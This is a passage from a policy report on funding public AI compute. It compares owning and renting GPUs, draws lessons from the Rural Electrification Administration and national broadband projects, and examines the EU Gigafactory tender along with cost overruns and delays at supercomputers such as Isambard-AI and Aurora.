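Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a commercial data centre keeps its chips busy 70 per cent of the time, and Epoch AI assumes 71. A public machine that kept its chips as busy would be clearly cheaper than renting in six of the nine cases. The result depends as much on how long the chips stay useful as on the rental price. In Epoch AI's own model, which also counts the cost of capital, the one-gigawatt site costs a total of $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years.

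The formula overstates the advantage of owning. It leaves out interest, although including it at 4 per cent only raises the break-even from 47 to 51 per cent. More importantly, it assumes that rents stay constant for the life of the chip. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. If the $5.02 price fell by 20 per cent a year, more slowly than the H100 index did, a renter would pay an average of $3.38 over five years. The break-even would then rise to 69 per cent, which would eliminate the owner's advantage.

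Free access attracts jobs that nobody would have rented a chip for, so the utilisation figure in the comparison should count only the hours that the programme would otherwise have paid for.

This favours owning enough machines for steady demand and renting for the peaks. Suppose researchers need 1,000 chips all year and 3,000 in the six weeks before conference deadlines. The extra 2,000 would be busy for less than 12 per cent of the year, below every figure in the table. The same arithmetic makes sharing economical. A single laboratory may use its chips a third of the time, but fifty laboratories with different deadlines can keep a shared machine busy.

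The other reason to own a machine is control. The operator can clear the whole machine for one large experiment, or let researchers change low-level software that a cloud company would keep closed. But the operator has to guess, years ahead, which hardware people will want, while a voucher holder with the wrong chip can switch the next day. Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, some of whom saw ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, as the "wrong bet" because it has only general-purpose processors and is poorly suited to AI research.

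### How the REA lent to farmers

The REA at first hoped to work through private power companies. Their joint proposal in 1935 exceeded the agency's $100 million budget and offered less coverage than the agency wanted, according to *Electrifying Rural America* (Econ Focus, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 2020). *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) adds that the REA required low electricity rates, and that many companies did not apply because they expected to lose money at those rates. About 90 per cent of the funds went to cooperatives instead.

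Cooperatives borrowed for 25 years at between 2.69 and 3 per cent, a rate the REA tied to the government's own long-term borrowing costs, when most loans of this kind cost 6 per cent. A $1,000 loan at 3 per cent requires payments of $57 a year for 25 years. To a lender who could have earned 6 per cent, those payments are worth only $734 when the loan is made, so the other $266 is in effect a gift. Kitchens and Fishback estimate the subsidy at 18 to 26 per cent of the value of the loans, depending on the interest rate the cooperatives would otherwise have paid.

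The typical Rural Electrification Administration (REA) project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms. Repaying that at 3 per cent takes about $13,200 a year, or $16.50 per customer. Electricity cost far more, making up about three-quarters of what cooperatives paid out, and they mostly bought it wholesale from private utilities. The REA therefore rejected applicants who could not get a low enough wholesale price. Where nobody would sell at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, it could lend the cooperative money for a diesel power plant. Such plants accounted for less than 4 per cent of the loans, but according to Econ Focus the threat of building them was enough to help bring wholesale prices down.

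The REA gave electric cooperatives legal and practical help as well as money. Many states had no law under which such a cooperative could exist, so in 1937 the agency drafted one for them to copy. It provided for non-profit bodies with elected boards and one vote per member, and 23 states had passed a version by 1940. A member risked only a $5 joining fee, because the equipment served as collateral. But farmers had seen dairy cooperatives fail in the 1920s, and private companies sent people to local meetings to stir up fears about default. The agency also wrote standard wholesale contracts without the clauses that might ruin a small borrower. It had to approve each cooperative's managers, and it offered courses in management and bookkeeping.

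REA engineers then made the lines cheaper. Farms needed a different kind of supply from cities, so the engineers could use simpler wiring, leave out bulky hardware and set the poles twice as far apart. Together with bulk purchasing and assembly-line crews, these changes cut the cost from $2,000 a mile to $850 and the construction time by more than half. By 1940 borrowers had built more than 250,000 miles of line and connected over 956,000 farms.

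The borrowers also repaid their loans. In 1960 less than 1 per cent of the loans were more than 30 days behind, whereas the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, another 1930s agency, foreclosed on a fifth of its loans. This was partly because the REA chose safe borrowers. It had far more applicants than money, and Kitchens and Fishback found that it favoured projects close to the existing grid, where service was cheap enough for customers to repay. The repayment record is therefore weak evidence that the most remote farms could have repaid the same debt.

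### Whether a university cooperative could repay a loan

Several of the REA's methods would suit a cooperative of universities that shared a computing cluster. A central agency could write a standard contract for buying or renting chips, so that no university had to negotiate alone with a much larger company. It could also train cluster managers, who are scarce. A model law for forming cooperatives would matter less, since universities already know how to form consortia, as those in New York did with Empire AI.

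The agency could also publish a cheap standard design. Rural lines became cheaper once engineers stopped building them like city lines, and research clusters may not need everything a commercial data centre has. A training run that regularly saves its progress can resume after a power cut. According to Sarı, customers who accept interruptions already pay about 46 per cent less than the on-demand price, although much of that discount probably reflects spare capacity that would otherwise earn nothing.

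The savings would be smaller than the REA's, because a better design can't make the chips cheaper. Physical infrastructure accounts for $2.5 million of Bernstein's $5.9 million rack. If engineers cut that cost by the same proportion as the REA cut the cost of a mile of line, the whole rack would cost about a quarter less.

Repayment is the harder problem. Suppose 20 universities borrow $40 million for 500 chips, at 3 per cent over five years. They would pay $8.7 million a year on the loan and about $2.3 million in running costs, a total of $550,000 per university. At 70 per cent utilisation, each GPU-hour would cost $3.58, below the advertised reserved price of $5.02. At 40 per cent it would cost $6.27, and renting would have been cheaper.

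The short life of the chips causes most of the difficulty. Each $1,000 borrowed costs $218 a year over five years, almost four times the payment on a 25-year loan. Low interest rates also help much less on a short loan, since lending at 3 per cent when the market charges 6 is worth 27 per cent of a 25-year loan but only 8 per cent of a five-year one. An electric cooperative could buy less power when its members used less, but about 80 per cent of the compute cooperative's costs are loan payments, which stay the same even if nobody uses the cluster.

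Universities, unlike the farmers, would have to pay out of research grants. If a government added money for compute to those grants, it would be repaying its own loan. That may be a sensible way to distribute a subsidy, but the loan would not remove the need for one.

A lender that insisted on repayment would also tend to pick the wrong members, because the safest borrowers are research-intensive universities with large grants and industrial partners, which already have the most compute. Loans make more sense for the buildings and grid connections, which outlast the chips. A cooperative could finance these with loans of 20 years or more and receive the chips as a grant.

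### Buying time in advance from the European Gigafactories

The European Union's scheme leaves building and ownership to industry. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), published at the end of July, seeks consortia for up to seven sites. The EU and member states would pay for a share of the computing time.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
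|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU payment per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible later EU payment per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match each EU payment, which is how the total could reach €10 billion. Only €2 billion of that, half from the EU and half from member states, is for the first stage. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. EuroHPC JU estimates that a site will cost at least €4–5 billion, so the €2 billion of firm public money covers 6 or 7 per cent of the cost of seven sites. The EU's share also can't exceed 17 per cent of what a site spends on computing equipment, so a medium site would have to spend about €590 million on equipment to receive the full €100 million.

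In return, the public authorities get a guaranteed amount of computing time for five years, at prices the consortium sets in its bid. At the medium sites, half the time is for managed platforms on which people develop and train models, and half is for ready-to-use services, such as models the operator already hosts. At the large sites, the split is 60 to 40. Access to a ready-made model may help a small firm or a town council, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to change a model or look inside it.

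The tender does not fix an hourly price. If the price were €3 per H100-equivalent hour, the committed funding would keep about 1,500 chips running at each medium site and 3,000 at each large one, or 6 to 8 per cent of the opening capacity. The total across all seven sites would be about 15,000 chips, nearly three times as many as Isambard-AI has. Perhaps 8,500 of them would be for people who build or study models.

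A public user could not count on having many machines at once. Operators only have to make their best efforts to set aside one large block for jobs such as training a big model, and they schedule public work alongside commercial work.

The consortium carries most of the risk. It pays for the building and its operation, has up to 18 months from signing the contract to get ready, and receives nothing until the site passes a technical audit. It therefore bears the risk of late or over-budget construction, and it must find customers for the remaining capacity. It also has to submit a binding plan for the expansion, although the public money for that stage is only an estimate.

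Taxpayers are exposed to a fall in prices. The contract protects them a little, since prices for the expansion, adjusted for chip performance, can't exceed those in the original bid. But if market rents fell by 20 per cent a year, a buyer with a fixed five-year price would pay about 50 per cent more than one who renewed every year. Some private buyers may already be in that position. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers describe AI start-ups that rented more servers than they now need.

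In guidance before the tender, EuroHPC JU planned to let builders choose between an upfront contribution to equipment and payments over five years, which would be increased to cover the builder's cost of capital. At 6 per cent, €100 million upfront is equivalent to five annual payments of about €24 million, or €119 million in total. The tender offers only the five-year payments, so the public pays nothing for a site that never opens, but the consortium has to borrow more.

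The purchase may not cause anything to be built. A consortium that can sell over 90 per cent of its opening capacity commercially could probably have gone ahead without the EU, and a customer for the remainder is unlikely to save one that can't. The scheme matters most for projects just short of what lenders require, where a reliable public customer could be enough to secure the loan. The €20 billion or more of private investment that EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) predicts probably includes money for sites that would have been built anyway.

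Joint purchasing has also taken time. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay to a 100-megawatt site costs $540 million. That is more than twice the €200 million of firm public money for a medium site, which should eventually reach 120 megawatts. If joint purchasing holds up a project that was otherwise ready, the delay may easily cost more than the public purchase is worth.

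### Giving researchers credits

Credits are the quickest option and suit small projects best. The 10,000 GPU-hours that Britain offers newcomers would cost about $39,000 at Sarı's median H100 price of $3.92 an hour, roughly half the cost of buying and installing one new chip. An agency should rent rather than build for such a user if it can. The user can also switch to a better chip when one comes out, and if the project fails, nobody is left with the hardware.

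The value of compute credits depends on where people can spend them. On 5 November 2026, advertised prices for an H200 ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. A $100,000 credit buys almost 48,000 hours at the first price and about 7,300 at the second. The listings differ in storage, networking and reliability, but a sixfold gap still matters. When a company donates $1 million in credits at list prices, researchers may receive far less computing than they could buy with $1 million in cash. A programme should count donations in GPU-hours on a named chip, or let researchers take their credits to any approved supplier, which is closer to how IndiaAI's marketplace works.

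Credits also do not increase the supply of chips. During the shortage of early 2026, they would have sent more buyers after the same machines, and a group that needed several hundred connected chips would have struggled to find them at any price. Credits look much better in the present surplus. An agency with uncommitted money could also take over leases from start-ups that no longer want them, which is a reason to keep part of any compute budget in cash.

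### Whether the money mainly enriches chip and cloud companies

Critics object that all these schemes send public money to the companies whose dominance they are supposed to offset. Davies and Vipra warn that buying AI hardware in a concentrated market can channel public funds to near-monopolies, and that voucher schemes risk simply subsidising the incumbents. Some of their interviewees had seen governments end up paying for large domestic companies to buy from large foreign ones. Others pointed out that a government buying hardware specifically for AI has fewer possible suppliers, and so less bargaining power.

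The criticism is largely right about where the money goes. Compute hardware makes up $3.4 million of Bernstein's $5.9 million rack, so more than half of what an owner spends goes to chip and server makers, especially Nvidia. Credits also pay for the cloud company's margin. On the cost figures used above, an hour on a B300 costs its owner about $3.30 if the chip is busy 70 per cent of the time. When a user spends credits at the median on-demand price of $9.32 an hour, the seller has about $6 left for other expenses and profit, compared with $1.70 at the reserved price.

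The objection applies in another form to the Gigafactories, where large American cloud companies may be anchor customers. The services these companies sell from their part of a site need not meet the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest. European public money could therefore help finance buildings whose main tenants are the firms Europe wants to depend on less. EuroHPC JU responds that such customers help a site open early and cover its costs. Bidders must also plan to widen their customer base over time and to have European-controlled software running within four years of opening.

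The criticism seems wrong about the scale. The whole €10 billion, spent over six or seven years, would come each year to less than 0.5% of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies expect to invest in 2026 alone. Spending on public compute adds very little to these companies' income, and it is also too small to give governments much power to change the market by choosing what to buy.

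Davies and Vipra suggest that public facilities reserve some capacity for testing chips from smaller firms, and buy modular systems that don't tie them to one supplier. Both could help a new chip company win its first customers, but researchers would have to rewrite their code, which usually runs on Nvidia's software. Davies and Vipra would also consider requiring users to publish their results and share their models, which would affect who benefits from the research but not Nvidia's revenue. Competition law could do more. If regulators made Nvidia give rivals fair access to CUDA, the software its chips depend on, all buyers might eventually pay less, including those with no public support.

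The REA's history also suggests that a programme has not necessarily failed because it pays incumbents. Much of its cooperatives' money went to the private utilities that had declined to serve farms. The REA accepted these payments but kept them down through its price limit and its readiness to finance power plants. A compute agency could do the same. If it can run its own chips for $3.58 an hour, it has no reason to accept a long contract at $5.02, but suppliers are likely to lower their price only if they believe it would build.

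## Estimating cost and delay

An agency can only threaten to build for itself if it has a believable estimate of the cost. Governments have often got these estimates wrong, and the size of the error can be hard to measure because they rarely finish the same network or machine they costed. In Australia, the official cost of the National Broadband Network (NBN) went from $43 billion to $72.6 billion, then to $41 billion and $49 billion, within about six years. Those figures describe two different networks and use two different measures of cost. (Dollar figures for the NBN are Australian.)

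### Australia's estimates and what they covered

The Parliamentary Budget Office's *National Broadband Network Impact on the Budget* (2016) traces the official figures up to that year. Most are for peak funding, which is the most money that NBN Co, the state-owned network company, would need from its owner and lenders before its income covered its spending. Peak funding includes early operating losses, so it is higher than the cost of construction. The 2012 plan put construction at $37.4 billion and peak funding at $44.1 billion. Comparing one year's construction cost with another year's peak funding would therefore show a difference of several billion dollars even if neither estimate had changed.

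| Date | Official estimate | Network | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | up to $43bn of investment | Fibre to most premises | after eight years |
| December 2010 | $40.9bn peak funding | Fibre to 93% of premises, wireless and satellite for the rest | December 2020 |
| August 2012 | $44.1bn peak funding | The same | 2020–21 |
| December 2013 | $72.6bn peak funding | The same | June 2024 at the earliest |
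| December 2013 | $41.0bn peak funding | Mixed technologies, including old copper and cable lines | 2020 |
| 2015 | $49bn peak funding (range $46–56bn) | Mixed technologies | 2020 |
| Late 2018 | $51bn | Mixed technologies | 2020 |

A cost overrun can be measured only by comparing figures for the same network. The estimate for full fibre rose by 65 per cent in the 16 months to December 2013, with no change of design. The Parliamentary Budget Office attributed this to slow construction, slow take-up and lower revenue per customer, so part of the rise came from lower income rather than higher building costs. The estimate for the mixed network then rose by 24 per cent, from $41 billion to $51 billion. The 19 per cent difference between the 2009 figure of $43 billion and the 2018 figure of $51 billion is not a useful measure of overrun, because most of the country got a different and slower network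 from the one announced.

*How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* attributes most overruns to changes in design, increases in scope and inflation, and points out that each contributes to the others. When the design or scope has changed, project managers can argue, sometimes correctly, that the public paid more but got something better.

The government that took office in 2013 capped its equity in NBN Co at $29.5 billion and expected private lenders to supply the rest. In November 2016 it announced that it would lend the company the remaining $19.5 billion, at about 3.7 per cent interest. The government kept to its equity cap, but taxpayers' total exposure reached $49 billion. The loan cost the budget less than the equity because the government could borrow at about 2.5 per cent, below the rate it charged NBN Co. The equity paid no dividends, and the Parliamentary Budget Office expected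 financing it to cost $2.1 billion a year by 2026–27.

By June 2016 the government had invested $20.3 billion and valued its stake at $13.1 billion, mainly because NBN Co had accumulated $8.3 billion of losses. Any network loses money before it has customers, so this fall in value was not a cost overrun. The drop in NBN Co's forecast annual return was more worrying. It fell from 7.1 per cent in 2012 to between 3.2 and 3.7 per cent in 2016, which left little margin for further shortfalls.

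NBN Co is now replacing much of the copper. An upgrade programme covering 1.5 million premises finished in December 2025. The next stage will run fibre to nearly all of the 600,000 or so premises where fibre still stops at a street cabinet, and should finish by December 2030. The Australian Government has promised up to $3 billion of new equity for this work and NBN Co is adding more than $800 million, which comes to roughly $6,300 per premises. NBN Co reported that 40 per cent of its fixed-line network was on fibre in June 2026. Its net debt was $27.5 billion, and it lost $811 million before tax for the year.

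### Whether full fibre would have cost less

Mike Quigley, NBN Co's first chief executive, blamed the later delays and cost increases on the change of design. The mixed network did cost $10 billion more than the 2013 estimate, and crews then had to return to many of the same streets with fibre. Copper is also expensive to keep. NBN Co's direct network costs fell by 12 per cent in the year to June 2026, which the company attributes partly to having more customers on fibre.

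Defenders of the switch reply that the fibre plan was already failing. By November 2013 the network ran past only about 355,000 premises. A mixed network could reach most homes sooner and start earning money. There was also a case for waiting, because NBN Co saw little demand for fast connections in the mid-2010s and the cost of connecting a home to fibre has since fallen. By June 2026, 47 per cent of NBN Co's customers had plans of 100 megabits per second or more.

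On spending alone, Australia's switch away from its original fibre plan probably saved money. Adding the latest $3.8 billion upgrade to $51 billion gives a total almost $18 billion below the $72.6 billion forecast for the original plan. The earlier upgrades would have to have cost that much to cancel the saving. But this sum mixes peak funding with construction costs, and Australia still has much less fibre than the original plan promised. The $72.6 billion forecast was also produced under a government that had campaigned against the fibre plan, and we can't know whether it was too high because that network was never built.

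### New Zealand's fixed contribution and India's changing plan

New Zealand's government set its contribution to a national fibre network at NZ$1.35 billion and required its partners to cover the rest, which had to be at least half the cost. The aim was to reach 75 per cent of the population by 2019. The government divided the country into 33 areas and received 36 bids. Chorus won 69 per cent of the work, after its parent, Telecom New Zealand, agreed to split its network from its retail business. Three local companies, backed by power-line firms or Christchurch's city council, won the rest.

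The partners finished this stage at the end of 2019, on schedule. By then the government had raised the target to 87 per cent, funding the expansion partly with NZ$300 million that partners had repaid. It invested about NZ$1.5 billion in total, much of it in interest-free loans due by 2036, and gave up an estimated NZ$600 million in interest.

New Zealand's NZ$1.5 billion is not directly comparable with Australia's $51 billion, because it leaves out the partners' money and the programme did not have to serve the most remote 13 per cent of people. Bill Morrow, who ran NBN Co after Quigley, also argued that New Zealand had an easier start because its old telephone monopoly had already separated its network. New Zealand's record is good evidence that a fixed contribution protects taxpayers when trenches cost more than expected, but much weaker evidence that fibre is cheap.

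India's BharatNet shows how changes in scope can make the first estimate of little use. In 2011 the government approved the programme to bring fibre to about 250,000 village councils within two years, for roughly ₹200 billion. By the end of 2017 it had connected the first 100,000, and that year the government raised the budget to about ₹420 billion. In 2023 it approved a further plan for ₹1.4 trillion, seven times the original figure. But the 2023 plan covers more villages, a more reliable network layout and ten years of maintenance, so most of the increase is not overrun. The delay is easier to judge, because the programme was meant to take two years and was still under way after twelve.

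### Forecasting from the record of similar projects

Planners usually build an estimate from the inside, by listing the parts of a project and adding up their prices. Such lists leave out whatever nobody thought of. Reference-class forecasting corrects for this with the record of finished projects:

1. Choose a group of similar projects that are complete, including the embarrassing ones.
2. For each, divide the final cost by the estimate at the decision to build.
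3. Arrange these ratios in order, and decide how large a risk of overspending is acceptable.
4. Multiply the new estimate by the ratio that matches that risk.

A sponsor willing to accept a one-in-five chance of overspending should use the ratio of final to estimated cost that four-fifths of past projects stayed within. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* notes that the resulting estimate allows for optimism and some unforeseeable problems, since both affected the earlier projects.

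Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects at Oxford, has collected the best-known data. Lin's *The sobering reality of project cost overruns* reproduces his averages for many types of project.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

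The average cost overrun for information technology (IT) projects is misleading, because most of them do fairly well. In *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival summarises a later study by Flyvbjerg's group of 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT. Only 41 per cent of the IT projects went over budget, but 18 per cent overran by more than half, and by an average of 453 per cent. If the overall average overrun is about 73 per cent, the other 82 per cent of projects must have come in around 10 per cent under budget on average, so the worst 18 per cent account for the whole average overrun.

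Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that IT overruns follow a power law. Far out in such a distribution, the chance that the cost ratio exceeds some value x is proportional to

x^(−α)

where a smaller α means more extreme cases. The underlying study, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), found IT to be the only one of 23 project types with an α of 1 or less, and Percival gives the figure as 0.92. Of the projects that reach some very high cost ratio, about 53 per cent (2^−0.92) would then go on to exceed twice that ratio. With an α of 3, only 12.5 per cent would.

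A power law with an α of 1 or less has no finite average. Real projects can't cost an infinite amount, because somebody eventually cancels them, but the average of a sample tends to rise as the sample grows and includes more disasters. This may be why Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average overrun of only 27 per cent among 1,471 projects.

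Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect the cause is that parts of an IT system depend on one another. In their computer simulation, a fault in one component forced changes in others, and these chain reactions sometimes grew very large. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce such a pattern, though other mechanisms could too.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found in *Overspend?* that the typical public-sector IT project kept to its budget but took 24 per cent longer than planned. About 18 per cent of projects overran by more than a quarter, and each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk.

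Choosing the group of similar projects is the hard part for a compute programme. If a cluster has an inside estimate of £225 million and its sponsor accepts an 18 per cent chance of overspending, the public-sector figures suggest adding 25 per cent, for a budget of £281 million, while the larger collection suggests adding 50 per cent, for £338 million. Adding the 73 per cent average would give £389 million, which is more than most projects need but far less than the worst overruns would require.

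The cost risk of a cluster of standard chips is probably closer to that of a solar farm than to that of a tax agency's new software, because the buyer orders thousands of identical units at a contract price. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* proposes that one-off design and hasty decisions cause extreme overruns, and that modular design is one remedy. An untried chip, or special software for accounts and scheduling, carries much more of the usual IT risk, so a sponsor could estimate these parts separately from the standard hardware. The sponsor should also hold some of the reserve centrally, as Percival recommends, since no single project can afford to set aside enough for a fivefold overrun.

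### Building Isambard-AI

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer was built for the planned price but finished late. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods report in *Isambard-AI* (2024) that in July 2023 the government asked supercomputer centres whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol was already preparing another supercomputer in a car park on a science park, where it had up to 5 megawatts of power. It proposed 3,000 GPUs, but the government asked for as many as the power supply would support. In mid-October the manufacturer HPE won a contract for what became a 5,448-GPU machine.

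The university saved time by using a modular data centre, which arrives on lorries in factory-built sections. The first module came on 11 March 2024, and crews assembled it in 24 hours. A first group of 168 GPUs was running about two weeks later. Planning permission took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. Enlit World reports that the local network operator put in the 5-megawatt connection in three weeks, using a few hundred metres of cable from an existing substation. A site without spare power nearby could not expect to be connected as quickly.

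Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges 225m to fund University of Bristol AI supercomputer build* gave summer 2024 as the supercomputer's opening date. By April 2024, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the full system to be in production by the end of that year. Outside users started in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. That was about a year after the first announced date, and 22 months after the contract instead of the planned 12.

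The university nevertheless presents the project as unusually fast, with some justification. It says supercomputers of this size typically take three to five years from funding to deployment. A forecaster who relied on that record in late 2023 would have predicted an opening between late 2026 and late 2028, which would have been more than a year too late. The modular design made older projects an even worse guide than the 12-month target, which was ten months too short.

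The government pledged £225 million for the Bristol supercomputer in 2023, and the University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* gave the same price in July 2025. The price probably held partly because the government fixed the budget and the power supply and let the supplier work out how many GPUs would fit within those limits. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reports a further £75 million of running costs over five years, which matches McIntosh-Smith and colleagues' estimate of over £300 million for the whole service.

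| Yearly cost of Isambard-AI over five years | |
|---|---|
| Hardware, data centre and plant (£225 million ÷ 5) | £45 million |
| Electricity, staff and other running costs (£75 million ÷ 5) | £15 million |
| Total | £60 million |

The machine has 5,448 GPUs, which provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. The total works out at £1.26 per available GPU-hour, or £1.80 per GPU-hour used if the GPUs are busy 70 per cent of the time. These figures spread the entire purchase over five years, although the plant and grid connection should last longer. To keep the service going, a government would need about £45 million a year for replacement, and more to keep up with improvements in other machines.

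Electricity is the largest running cost. A constant load of 5 megawatts uses 43.8 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost £8.8 million at an assumed 20 pence per kilowatt-hour. Most of the rest of the £15 million pays for the support team.

Cooling greatly affected how many GPUs Isambard-AI could run on 5 megawatts. The university says that liquid cooling adds only 6 per cent to the computer's electricity use, compared with 90 to 100 per cent for cooling in traditional air-cooled supercomputers. With a 90 per cent overhead, the same 5 megawatts would have supported only about 3,000 of these GPUs.

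### Two supercomputers that came late

ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer for general research, opened 18 months late. *Automated service monitoring in the deployment of ARCHER2* (2023) describes the original plan, which was to remove the old machine, ARCHER, in February 2020 and open the new one in May. The pandemic disrupted this plan, and HPE had trouble developing its new Cray EX computers and the Slingshot network that connects them. The operators therefore kept ARCHER running until January 2021 and installed a temporary system with four of the 23 cabinets, which all users could access from November 2020. The full machine arrived in February 2021 and opened that November.

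The temporary system and the extra year of ARCHER meant researchers always had a system to use. A compute programme that replaces its machines every five years could do the same by keeping each old machine until its replacement has run real jobs for a month or two. Even so, the nine months between delivery and opening used up 15 per cent of a five-year life.

Isambard-AI uses the same family of HPE computers and the same type of network as ARCHER2, but it was bought four years later, when HPE had presumably fixed many of the early problems. HPE did part of that work while the British government waited for ARCHER2. A sponsor that wants a reliable delivery date should choose a system that another buyer has already installed.

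Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, departed much further from its original plan. The US Department of Energy announced a $200 million award for it in 2015, according to the University of Chicago, and planned a 180-petaflop machine (180 thousand trillion calculations per second) for 2018. In 2017 Intel postponed it to 2021 and promised a much faster machine. The new contract was worth more than $500 million, according to R&D World's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to Deliver First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019). Workers installed the last parts in June 2023, and researchers got access in January 2025, according to *Aurora’s First Year* by ALCF, the centre that runs the machine.

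| Machine | Planned opening | Full opening to users | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | summer 2024 | August 2025 | about 1 year |
| ARCHER2 | May 2020 | November 2021 | 18 months |
| Aurora, 2019 plan | 2021 | January 2025 | more than 3 years |
| Aurora, 2015 plan | 2018 | January 2025 | more than 6 years |

Aurora's price rose by at least 150 per cent, mostly because the machine became more powerful. The finished machine has reached 1,012 petaflops on the standard benchmark, so the price per petaflop fell from about $1.1 million to about $0.5 million. Its power supply also grew, from 13 megawatts to about 39, and the operator has to pay for that power every year. The delay is harder to justify. Some of the roughly 18 months between the last installation and the opening went on testing, which every new machine needs, but 18 months is 30 per cent of a five-year working life.

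Three machines are too few for a reliable forecast, and two of them are well known because they were late. A better record would list, for every public supercomputer of the past ten years, the opening date in the original contract and the date an outside researcher first ran a job on the full system. Governments already have this information and could publish it at almost no cost. Until they do, a sponsor whose supplier promises delivery in 12 months should probably set aside money to rent compute for another year.

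### Signs that an estimate is failing

The NBN's full-fibre estimate rose by $28.5 billion at the end of 2013, but there had been good evidence since April 2011 that it was too low. That month, NBN Co suspended its main construction tender because the 14 bidders' prices were unacceptably high. Bids are good evidence because bidders lose money if they underestimate costs. Yet NBN Co's next plan, in August 2012, raised peak funding by only 8 per cent.

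Progress figures can also be misleading. At one point NBN Co counted 722,000 premises as passed by its fibre, but 64,000 of them could not yet get a service. People running compute programmes face a similar temptation to announce chips delivered, but a monthly count of the GPU-hours that outside researchers have used is more useful.

A project may also disappear from official documents. insideHPC's *Is Aurora Morphing into an Exascale AI Supercomputer?* (2017) reported that Aurora, due the following year, was missing from the Department of Energy's budget request. Intel had no comment, and a department spokesman said only that the contract was "not cancelled".

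A sponsor can decide in advance how to respond to signs of rising cost or delay. It might order an independent review if bids exceed the estimate by 15 per cent, or if the date for the first outside user slips by three months. The review should price the original design and any alternative on the same day and by the same measure, as NBN Co's 2013 review did. Percival also recommends agreeing at the start on the conditions for cancelling a project, which is far easier to do before a minister has opened the building.

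### When to buy the chips

A delay before the order and a delay after delivery have very different costs. Suppose a government plans to retire a machine five years after delivery, but the building isn't ready for the first year. The government loses 20 per cent of the machine's working life. If rents fall by 20 per cent a year, it loses 30 per cent of what the computing would have sold for over the five years. Running the machine for a sixth year would recover the hours, but they would be worth much less, and the government would still have lost 20 per cent of the five-year value.

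If the government waits a year before ordering, the same money may buy better chips. The table assumes that the budget would buy machines providing 100 units of computing a year if spent today, and that machines start running on delivery unless otherwise stated.

| Decision | Computing by the end of year 5 | Computing in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Order now | 500 | 0 |
| Order now, but the chips stand idle for a year | 400 | 0 |
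| Wait a year, and the money buys 30% more computing | 520 | 130 |
| Wait a year, and it buys the same amount | 400 | 100 |
| Wait a year, and it buys 28% less | 288 | 72 |

If a programme waits a year to buy computers, researchers can use them for only four of the first five years. They get more computing in total over that period only if the same money buys over 25 per cent more capacity after the wait. Even then, they have nothing in the first year, and a safety researcher may need to study today's models while people are still using them.

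The last row reflects the shortage of early 2026, when H100 rents rose so much that by April the same money bought 28 per cent fewer hours than in December. Memory had also been scarce and expensive since late 2025, which raised the price of complete servers. Rents and purchase prices don't move exactly together, but a government that had delayed its order in the hope of a lower price would probably not have got one. By late November, with servers unsold and rents falling, waiting looked sensible again. Ministries are unlikely to predict such changes, since chip companies and their investors did not.

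It is safer to tie the timing of the chip purchase to the site's progress. The government can start early on planning permission, power and cooling, which take longest and lose little value if they are ready before the chips. It can sign the chip contract once it has a firm date for electricity, with delivery just before that date. The contract could let the buyer take a newer chip at the same price if the supplier releases one before delivery. If the site is delayed, the government should postpone delivery or have the supplier run the chips elsewhere until the building is ready.

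The five-year life is only an assumption. Isambard-AI's running costs are about £0.31 per available GPU-hour, or roughly $0.42, while the H100 rental index was $2.80 in March 2026. If that rent falls by 30 per cent a year, it will reach $0.42 in a little over five years. If it falls by 20 per cent a year, it will take more than eight. Until then, running the old chips costs less than renting the same ones, provided the old chips don't fail too often and current software still supports them.

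The stronger reason to replace chips early is the power supply. Old GPUs in Bristol use 5 megawatts, and newer ones could do several times as much work with the same power. Where power is scarce, a sponsor may want to retire working machines after four or five years and give them to a university with spare electricity.

Buying in stages reduces the risk of ordering everything in a bad year. A government that spends a fifth of its budget each year pays close to the average price, and its machines don't all become obsolete at once. But five small purchases of different chips are hard to use as a single machine, and a group that needs 2,000 identical GPUs for one experiment may find that no part of the system is large enough. Two or three larger purchases over five years would be a reasonable compromise for a programme that serves both such groups and users with smaller jobs.

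## Deciding who runs the programme and who can change it

A plan to buy chips in two or three stages works only if somebody still has the money and the authority when the second stage begins. By then a new minister may want a different machine, different users, or to spend the money elsewhere. In the United States, for example, a new administration rewrote the rules of the BEAD broadband programme in June 2025, after more than three years of preparation, when the states had spent less than 1 per cent of the money.

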